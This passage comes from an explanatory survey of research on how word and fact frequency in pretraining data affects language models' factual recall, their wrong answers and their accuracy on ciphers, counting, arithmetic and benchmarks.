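Nadkarni and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge samples of the documents that each method had found. Depending on the questions and the method, only 10 to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, although more were on a related topic. BM25 found more relevant documents than DPR, which fits its larger effect on accuracy.

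### Removing facts from a whole stage of training

Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one short stretch of the training data, so earlier documents could still have contributed to what the model learned. Oji and colleagues changed all the Persian text used to train their models. They trained separate copies of a 572-million-parameter English model on different versions of a Persian web corpus of 60.5 billion tokens.

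Each copy was tested on 500 facts, with one right answer and four deliberately similar wrong ones to choose from. For an Iranian poet's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers would be other major Iranian cities, so a model could not succeed just by associating a Persian name with Iran. Random guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26% without any Persian training, so 26% is a more realistic baseline.

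| Text removed from the Persian corpus | Share of corpus removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts the model got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| All sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Random sentences naming no subject or answer from the test | 7.8% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
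| All of it (English model only) | 100% | 26.0% | 24.1% |

Removing the sentences that named both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered it by 14.2 points, so the sentences that a sentence-level co-occurrence count would include account for less than half of that drop.

The model might have answered the remaining questions from its English training. The last column of the table helps test this because it covers only facts the model got wrong in English. On those facts, a model trained without the linking sentences still scored 30.1%. A model trained without any mention of the subject scored 24.4%, almost the same as the model with no Persian training. Oji and colleagues conclude that removing the linking sentences left usable evidence in the Persian text. They suspect that the model learned from the wider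 document, where one sentence may name a person and the next may give his birthplace but call him only "he".

Deleting 8.5% of a corpus could harm a model simply because it has less to learn from. To control for this problem, which weakened Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, Oji and colleagues made another version of the corpus by deleting a similar amount of text at random, while keeping every sentence that named a subject or answer from the test. A model trained on that version scored 47.2%, statistically indistinguishable from the 46.6% with the full corpus. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the particular sentences removed, not from the amount of text.

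Another possibility is that the model did badly because it had never seen the subjects' names in Persian. To check, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with ones that contained the name but gave no useful information. Accuracy was even lower, at 28%. When they phrased the test items as questions instead of statements, the model trained on these replacements did slightly better than the one trained without the names, so the difference between the two is unreliable. Seeing the names alone clearly did not make up for losing the original sentences.

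Some English knowledge carried over to Persian. With all Persian mentions of the subjects removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4% of those it did not. Accuracy was higher for subjects mentioned more often in English. It was near the floor for those with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46 to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. A search of only the Persian corpus would have returned a count of zero for all of these subjects.

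Oji and colleagues studied one small model and two languages with different scripts, so the amount of transfer could be quite different for, say, English and Spanish.

### What the usual count misses

Frequency therefore affects what a model can recall, but co-occurrence counts miss much of the text that the model learns from. In *From Data to Knowledge* (*The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)*, 2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight small models on Wikipedia and searched the same text for sentences that named both parts of each test fact. They found no such sentence for 966 of about 7,700 facts. One of the larger models, with 432 million parameters, still chose the right answer for 17% of those facts, compared with 22% of facts that had a single matching sentence.

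Early in training, the same model got only 9% right among facts with no matching sentence so far. Most of those facts later gained a match, so the two scores cover different sets of facts. Some right answers must also have been guesses, since the model was choosing from a list. But the increase suggests that the model learned something useful from sentences that did not name both parts of the fact, even if it learned only which answers were plausible.

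To describe how accuracy rises with frequency, the researchers fitted a curve to all eight models:

probability of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of matching sentences and α measures how quickly a particular model learns from them. When *x* is zero, the formula gives 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 for every model, so the curve starts at 12%. Christoph and colleagues suggest that it starts above zero either because their simple search missed some relevant sentences or because the models made educated guesses from related facts.

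Better searching can fix only the first of these. *LMEnt* tested searches on 1,000 entities and found that adding alternative names, such as "The Queen City" for Buffalo, New York, made the results worse because many of those names also refer to other things. In one version, only 27% of the passages retrieved were about the right entity when results far down the list were included. *LMEnt*'s own method, which uses context to work out what each name or phrase refers to, stayed above 97%. It also found more correct passages than the simpler searches for 66 to 80% of entities.

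Counting errors usually weaken the measured relationship between frequency and accuracy, so a low R² is only weak evidence against a frequency effect. Even when a model gets a fact wrong and the count for that fact is zero, the corpus may still state the fact in a sentence that the search missed.

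## When common associations replace the right answer

A shortage of text about Dante's birthplace can explain why a model fails to name it, but not why the model answers "Rome" rather than "Oslo". Predicting the wrong answer requires counting the text that supports the other possible answers as well as the right one. A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact appears thousands of times in its training data, because the data supports another answer more strongly.

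### How a stronger association wins

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps by which a model usually recalls a fact. The early layers build a representation of the subject that includes many of its attributes. The middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, and the last layers pick out one attribute as the answer. They can pick the wrong one. For example, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu.

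Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented corpus in which Canada appears 246 times with Toronto and 19 times with Ottawa. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Canada is", and that it weighs the evidence as follows:

1. "Canada" favours Toronto by 246 to 19, or about 13 to 1. On this evidence alone, Toronto has a probability of 93% and Ottawa 7%.
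2. "Capital" favours Ottawa by, say, 10 to 1.
3. Together, the two words favour Toronto by 13 to 10. Toronto now has a probability of 56% and Ottawa 44%, so the model answers "Toronto".

If "capital" favoured Ottawa by 50 to 1 instead, Ottawa would win with 79%. Ten times as much text about Canada would not help if the proportions stayed the same, because Toronto would still lead by 13 to 1. A strong answer prior (a tendency to give a common answer whatever the subject) has a similar effect, but the wrong answer then leads because it is common overall. Real models do not multiply counts this neatly, but the example shows why the count for the right answer is not enough to predict whether a model will fail.

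### How often the wrong answer is the more common one

Kang and Choi tested the idea on GPT-J, whose training corpus they could search. In 38% of its errors, the model chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For instance, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. In the corpus, 5,167 documents mentioned both Bell Labs and Google, while 1,744 mentioned both Bell Labs and Nokia.

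Co-occurrence counts favoured the wrong answer in 38% of errors, but not in the other 62%. The share of errors where they did rose from 0% for facts with the strongest co-occurrence to 95% for those with the weakest. Part of this rise is automatic, because when the right answer seldom appears with the subject, more wrong answers have higher counts.

Following co-occurrence is usually a good strategy. Kang and Choi built a simple program that chose, from a list of possible answers, the one that shared the most documents with the subject. It was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J choosing from the same list. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that learning co-occurrences is enough for simple questions but not for using a fact flexibly in reasoning.

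*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) looked at wrong answers in three subject areas. It measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. The table gives the range across five open models.

| Question | Errors where the wrong answer is more popular than the right one | Errors where the wrong answer shares more Wikipedia articles with the subject |
|---|---|---|
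| Who directed this film? | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Who performed this song? | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 69–79% | 33–47% |

If models chose wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, the wrong answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The results for films and songs are close to half, so they are weak evidence that popularity decides the answer. The basketball results are clearly higher, and the models also did worst on those questions. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different places, which suggests that it strongly favors certain places regardless of the player. When a model has learned little about a player, it often names a big city.

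For films and songs, the wrong answer seldom appeared with the subject more often than the right one did, so co-occurrence is useful for detecting errors. Ni and colleagues classified the model's answers as right or wrong with about 87% accuracy for both films and songs, using only the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject and the model's answer. Accuracy was only 62% for basketball players, whose birthplaces seldom appear with their names.

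### Knowledge overshadowing

Researchers call one version of this problem knowledge overshadowing. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associates "North Korea" with him so strongly that "singer" hardly affects the answer.

Zhang and colleagues define the effect using two groups of training statements that share most of their words but have different answers. If the common group has *m* statements and the less common one has *n*, their relative popularity is *P* = *m*/*n*. The researchers measured how often a prompt from the less common group produced the common group's answer, and divided that by how often the model got the common group right. They called the result the relative hallucination rate, *R*, and fitted this formula:

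*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here α and *P*₀ are constants that depend on the setting. Each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*. Neither group has to be rare, since only the ratio appears in the formula.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. *R* also rose with the logarithm of model size, and when the words that distinguished the two groups made up a smaller part of the prompt. The researchers then used the fitted formulas to predict errors in models fine-tuned on invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, equivalent to predicting 46% when the true rate is 50%.

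This is unusually accurate, but the training data were artificial. Random tokens have no meaning, so a model can't use general knowledge to tell the two groups apart, as it could with singers and politicians. The finding that larger models do worse may therefore not hold for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't accurately measure the popularity of knowledge in large natural corpora. The formula would need that measurement to predict a particular error in a commercial model.

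Researchers can detect overshadowing without searching a corpus. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that removes a word from the prompt and compares the model's output probabilities before and after. If the probabilities hardly change, the model was giving that word little weight.

Zhang and colleagues used the same comparison to fix wrong answers, by favouring the answers whose probability rises most when the neglected word is added. In the Canada example, adding "capital" raises Ottawa from 7% to 44% and lowers Toronto from 93% to 56%, so the method would choose Ottawa. On two sets of questions designed to cause overshadowing, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 41% to 65% on one and from 21% to 47% on the other. The model had evidently learned many right answers that it did not normally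 give.

### Choosing the more familiar of two names

The best causal evidence that frequency can determine a wrong answer comes from Chan and colleagues, whose models had to say whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on natural text mixed with correctly solved comparisons. At many points in training, they fitted a formula to predict which of two countries the model would choose:

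probability of choosing the first country = σ(*a* + *b* log(*n*₁/*n*₂) + *c* log(*v*₁/*v*₂))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the number of times each country's name has appeared in training so far, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the countries' areas, and *a* captures any preference for the first or last country in the prompt. The researchers removed each term in turn to see how much worse the predictions became without it.

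At first, the models chose the country that appeared more often in the training text. This tendency peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000, regardless of how many solved comparisons the text contained. After that, when solved comparisons made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models settled on choosing by position in the prompt and never learned the task. At 0.1%, they went through a shorter position stage and then began to answer correctly. At 1%, they skipped the position stage.

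Choosing the more frequently mentioned of two countries often identifies the larger one, because people write more about large countries. The correlation between the logarithms of a country's area and its number of mentions is 0.62. If both logarithms follow a bell curve, this method is right about 71% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.62)/π), compared with 50% for guessing.

To test whether uneven frequencies cause the habit, Chan and colleagues selected text in which the countries appeared about equally often. This made the frequency stage much weaker. When they also balanced the solved comparisons, the stage nearly disappeared and the models learned the task soonest. The researchers point out that selecting text this way also changes its topics, so frequency may not account for the whole difference. Models trained on ordinary, uneven text kept some of the habit. At the end of training, they were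 still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo 2, which was trained on natural text without added comparisons. They tested the 32-billion-parameter version on nine kinds of comparison, asking for the larger item and, separately, the smaller item for each kind. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. The model therefore probably had a general preference for common names, rather than using frequency as a clue to size. This preference helps when the question asks for the larger item.

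On questions about country area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to use the correct method after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never did and kept choosing by position. Frequency would therefore be a poor explanation for most of their final errors, though it described their earliest ones well.

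Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked fully trained models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked each model for the numbers being compared, such as the length of each river. For smaller models, surface cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did, so a model could give the right lengths and still choose the wrong river. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own numbers when those numbers were more reliable. Asking the models to reason step by step made them all use their numbers more.

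### Errors about popular subjects

If strong associations cause errors, some errors should become more common as the subject becomes better known. To test this, Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers that depend on the subject from those that do not. They blocked information about the subject from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

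Researchers asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions and used Wikipedia page views to divide the subjects into three groups by popularity. These are the results for the most and least popular groups.

| Subjects | Correct answers | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Models still make fewer errors overall on popular subjects, with a total error rate of 48%, compared with 95% on less popular ones. But association-driven errors make up 29% of all errors on popular subjects, compared with about 1% on less popular ones. Both groups have about four or five correct answers for each association-driven error, so a subject's popularity does little to distinguish correct answers from association-driven errors.

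Cheang and colleagues measured how well a subject's popularity separates a model's correct answers from its errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guessing. Popularity scored 0.48 for association-driven errors, compared with 0.87 for other errors. The model's confidence in its answer did no better on association-driven errors, at 0.49. A system that checks only answers about obscure subjects would therefore miss most of these errors.

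Training a model to decline such questions is also harder. After training on examples of each kind of error, the model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to association-driven errors, compared with 82% of those that had led to other errors.

The exact percentages depend on where the researchers set the boundary between the two kinds of error. They did not count how often each wrong answer appeared with its subject in the training data, so their test shows that the subject strongly influenced the wrong answer, but not that frequent co-occurrence was the reason.

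Popular facts can also be less stable when developers update a model. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* called a fact popular if many other facts in its collection of 432,562 had the same answer. It taught four models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and then tested them on connected facts they had previously gotten right.

In all four models, popular facts were more likely than rare ones to change from right to wrong. Changing a popular fact also tended to damage more of the facts connected to it, though this pattern was clear in only one model. The researchers tested only facts that the model already got right, so these results are compatible with the finding that rare facts are harder to learn.

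Part of the reason may be that a model can get a question right just because the answer is common. An update that weakens its preference for that answer could then change many responses at once. The researchers suggest instead that popular facts share more of the model's internal retrieval process with other facts. In one 9-billion-parameter model, 79.8% of the connected facts changed from right to wrong. Training the model to keep its original responses to a few popular facts reduced this to 68.0%. Using rare facts instead reduced it to 71.6%, and using randomly chosen facts reduced it to 74.7%.

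### Where co-occurrence stops predicting

Models can also learn general procedures that make co-occurrence a worse predictor. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of speech to children, which include notes about what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models had to learn the connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

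For 100 common nouns, the researchers measured how much easier a spoken word became to predict when the notes contained the matching word rather than a different one. They then checked how much of the variation between nouns was explained by co-occurrence in training (R²). In Transformers, the design behind most current language models, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the models kept getting better at using the notes. In the LSTM, an older design, R² kept rising, but the notes hardly helped the model predict the spoken words.

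A likely explanation is that the Transformers first learned individual pairs and later learned a procedure that works for any pair. Wu and colleagues found components in the middle layers that carry information from the word in the notes to the position just before the spoken word. Switching them off late in training raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random components made almost no difference. The fall in R² means that differences in co-occurrence no longer explained much of why some nouns did better than others, though the models may still have needed co-occurrence.

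Even for a single piece of knowledge, counts can predict one kind of output and not another. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 with two simple models that only count text. They gave OLMo 2 prompts such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether it continued with a past verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the year the model treats as the present. One count model counted how often each verb followed the exact phrase, and the other counted all sentences that contained both the year and the verb.

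| Model | Implied current year after the first stage of pretraining | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

Both count models moved in the same direction as OLMo 2 when the training data changed. The exact-phrase counts were closer to OLMo 2 after the first stage.

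How often each year appeared in the training data did not predict what the pretrained OLMo 2 models answered when van Adrichem and colleagues asked them directly for the current year. The most common year in the second-stage data was 2010, but the smaller model answered 2011 on average and the larger one 2016. The smaller model's answers also varied widely with the wording of the question. Both models consistently answered 2023 only after fine-tuning on example conversations, in which 2023 was the most common year.

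When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models gave that year in 94.6% of cases when asked directly, but used verb tenses consistent with it in only 1.7%.

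## Frequency effects on tasks that do not depend on memory

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 53% when it was a jumble of words. Reversing a list doesn't require remembering any facts, because the prompt contains every word of the answer and a simple rule gives their order. The difference in accuracy therefore suggests that frequency affects more than memory.

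McCoy and colleagues expected the tendencies a model learns in pretraining to persist when people use it for something other than predicting text, such as decoding a message. They therefore predicted that a model would do better on tasks that are common in its training text. They also predicted that it would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is.

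### How probability can outweigh a calculation

The argument about probable answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(input | output) measures the evidence for that answer, which is how well the question fits it. P(output) is the answer's output probability, which does not depend on the question.

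One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A test sentence ended in "bjy", which decodes to "owl", so the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own" instead. A perfect decoder would rule out "own", however probable the word was as output, because "own" never encodes to "bjy". A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives "own" some chance of being right, so the word's output probability can affect the answer.

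Suppose that "own" is 100 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence:

- If the letters favour "owl" by 50 to 1, "owl" still loses by 2 to 1.
- If the letters favour "owl" by 1,000 to 1, "owl" wins by 10 to 1.

The two words differ only in their last letter. At odds of 50 to 1, the model gives the favored letter a probability of about 98% before taking the sentence into account, and at 1,000 to 1, 99.9%. A small improvement in decoding can therefore change the answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it multiplied these two quantities, not that it does so.

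This is also why longer reasoning should eventually shrink the effect. Working through a cipher letter by letter can strengthen the evidence, but it does not make "owl" a more common word. But the accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers may grow before it shrinks. For example, a second question might have a right answer that is half as probable as its closest rival. With no evidence, the model gets both questions wrong. When the evidence favors the right answer by 50 to 1, the model gets the second question right, with final odds of 25 to 1, but still answers "own" to the first. When the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1, it gets both right. The effect is therefore easiest to see in a model of moderate ability.

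### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: two kinds of cipher, Pig Latin, reversing words, swapping articles with neighbouring words, counting, forming acronyms, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function and giving birthdays. Nearly all the prompts asked for the answer without written reasoning.

For several tasks, the researchers used 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by substituting unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and a still less probable set by shuffling the words in those sentences ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They couldn't see the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to these sentences, so they estimated them with GPT-2, an older open model. These are GPT-4's results for the most and least probable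 answers.

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The acronym task showed the smallest effect, perhaps because all the answers were real words, ranging from common ones like "stopped" to rare ones like "Gamelin". The article result is the hardest to interpret because the questions and answers share most of their text, so an improbable answer always came with an improbable question. Further experiments suggested that the answer's probability mattered more than the question's.

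The answer to a counting task is a number, and some numbers are much more common in text than others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29. Because longer lists are also harder to count, McCoy and colleagues compared numbers that are unusually common in web text with the two numbers on either side of them. Both models they tested were much more accurate on the common numbers, although the average list length was the same.

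The strongest support comes from tests that predicted the specific wrong answer as well as the failure. The models had to decipher ordinary sentences in which one word had been replaced with an implausible word of similar spelling. Both models gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

When the model had barely learned a cipher, its answers had little to do with the message. Asked to decode a sentence about a professor in rot-10, which moves each letter ten places, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This follows from the formula, because the output probability largely determines the answer when the evidence is weak.

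The probability of the question mattered less, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in rot-13 and 11% of jumbled ones. The question's probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversing words, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. The effects on counting were mostly small, and two of the four were opposite to the prediction. The exception was recalling birthdays, which depends on memory. Accuracy on that task ranged from 99% for the most frequently mentioned people to 23% for the least.

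Rot-13 allows a comparison between the effects of improbable input and improbable output. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 places back, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 still decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%. It did better when the improbable string was in the question than when it had to write that string.

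### Common and rare versions of a task

To test task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared common tasks with rarer ones that seem about equally complex. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | Decode rot-2 | 2% |
| Pig Latin, most common variant | 42% | Pig Latin, a rare variant | 23% |
| Pig Latin with the ending "-ay" | 39% | An invented version with "-uv" | 13% |
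| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common in ordinary text. The other function has no special use.

Sorting numbers served as a control for sorting words. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% accuracy for ascending order and 80% for descending.

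The frequency estimates are rough. McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher" and read the results to remove false matches, such as a gene called ROT2. They counted documents that mentioned a cipher, including those with no enciphered message to learn from. They also had to assume that C4 resembles the undisclosed training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Pig Latin counts come from another corpus, the Pile, and are small, ranging from 68 mentions of the most common variant to 8 of the rarest.

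Counting phrases can also miss tasks that people do without naming them. People often sort a list alphabetically without mentioning it, so the true ratio could be far from 150.

Some rare versions may be harder for reasons other than rarity. A model may have more trouble using the second letter of a word than the first, because it processes tokens rather than letters. Both models could spell more than 99% of 1,000 common words, so they had the information, but all letters may not have been equally easy to use. Prompt wording also affected accuracy on the linear function. Accuracy on the Fahrenheit formula rose when the prompt mentioned temperature, but it also rose when the only addition was "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input."

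The evidence that task frequency affects performance is weaker than the evidence that output probability does. In the output tests, the researchers kept the task fixed and changed only the answer, so they can be fairly confident that the answer caused the difference. In the task tests, they compared tasks that already differed in frequency. A retraining experiment could settle the question by adding many examples of rot-2 to a corpus and measuring whether the model learns to decode it as well as rot-13.

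### Written reasoning can still end in the wrong word

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested whether written reasoning removes these frequency effects. The researchers encoded seven-letter strings with a shift cipher, using all 25 possible shifts, and asked GPT-4 to decode them one letter at a time and then give the whole word. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

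GPT-4 scored zero on most shift ciphers when it didn't write out its steps, and averaged 32% when it did. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

Shift ciphers make it possible to separate difficulty from frequency. A shift of 25 is easy to decode because moving each letter one place forward undoes it, while a shift of 13 is the hardest because it takes 13 steps in either direction. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13, the most common shift in web text, where difficulty alone would have made it lowest. In a statistical model that included the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer, all three affected accuracy.

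On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. The researchers also recorded whether the letters it wrote in its steps were correct.

| Rot-13 results for 100 strings of each kind | Most probable | Least probable |
|---|---|---|
| All written letters correct, final answer correct | 15 | 7 |
| All written letters correct, final answer wrong | 1 | 9 |
| A written letter wrong, final answer correct | 55 | 19 |
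| A written letter wrong, final answer wrong | 29 | 65 |

In its intermediate steps, GPT-4 got every letter right for 16 of the common words and 16 of the improbable strings. The gap of 44 percentage points arose when it turned the letters into a final answer. For example, if the letters spelled "staz", it might answer "stay". Such changes often corrected mistakes in the steps for common words, but they also made the final answer wrong for 9 of the 16 improbable strings that GPT-4 had decoded correctly.

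Other results support the idea that written steps work by adding evidence. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level without any steps, so the benefit evidently came from the written letters themselves. But even with the letters written out, the model's answer still depended partly on the probability of the whole word. Nonsense strings make the conflict between the letters and that probability more severe than it would be in most real uses.

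### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. A month later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on it. (Yao had joined OpenAI by then.)

On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. The gap grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. This is consistent with the Bayesian argument, because better evidence improves accuracy on the easier cases first. On this task, training a model to reason made it much more accurate but no less sensitive to the probability of the answer. On swapping articles, o1 improved especially strongly.

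OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it used. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. This suggests that those questions were harder for o1, but it does not show whether o1 made its errors while reasoning or, like GPT-4, when turning correct steps into an answer.

The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared in o1. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word to be sorted began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also did better on rot-13 than on the rarer rot-12, but only when the answers were less probable. Even where accuracy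 was equal, o1 used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both versions.

It is unclear whether the effect persists in models from 2025 and 2026. Ku and colleagues restated the theory in 2025, but illustrated it with results from GPT-4. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and other models, without calculators or code, on tasks with one right answer, such as addition and replacing letters. Accuracy was high for short sequences but dropped sharply beyond a certain length. These models therefore still made errors on answers they could compute, but the study did not compare probable answers with improbable ones.

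Current models may well decode short rot-13 messages almost perfectly, which would hide any effect. A fair test would use tasks long or unusual enough to cause errors and compare error rates for probable and improbable answers. It would also have to stop the model from running code, since a program shifts letters the same way whatever words they spell.

### Common numbers in arithmetic

Before *Embers of Autoregression*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) linked number frequency to arithmetic accuracy in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, its training corpus. They compared the model's accuracy when the first number was among the most common 10% with its accuracy when the first number was among the least common 10%.

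With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication questions correctly, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. On addition questions, it scored 88% and the gap was 17 points. Converting decades to years only requires appending a zero. With sixteen examples in the prompt, GPT-J did this perfectly, so there was no gap.

A shortage of text cannot easily explain the multiplication result, because even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may have missed other explanations. An obvious one is that small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. For example, 10 × 18 is easier than 87 × 18, regardless of how often the numbers appear in text. The later counting experiment controlled for this better by comparing common numbers with their immediate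 neighbours.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the arithmetic test on a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. Using copies of the models saved throughout training, they counted how often each number had appeared by the time each copy was saved. Accuracy became correlated with frequency only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widened as training continued.

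Biderman and colleagues describe the correlation as a property that emerges in larger models. A simpler reading is that the smaller models rarely answered correctly, so they could not do better on common numbers than on rare ones. GPT-J's perfect score on decades also left no room for a gap between common and rare numbers. A gap of zero can therefore mean that a model has mastered a task or cannot do it at all, and only its overall accuracy shows which.

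### Word overlap and benchmark scores

A much cruder count can predict how well a model does on a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often words appear in a benchmark with how often they appear in a corpus, using this formula:

cross-entropy = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

*Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are *w*, *P*(*w*) is the same share in the corpus, and Σ means adding over every distinct word in the benchmark. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the corpus counts as 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and a word half as common counts as 11. If the average is one bit lower, the benchmark's words are typically twice as common in the corpus.

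Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters, on four corpora. On each of ten benchmarks, the models did better when they had trained on a corpus with lower cross-entropy. Other differences between the corpora, such as the quality of the writing, could explain this, so the researchers also selected the 20% of documents from each of two corpora whose words best matched seven benchmarks. They compared models trained on these documents with models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

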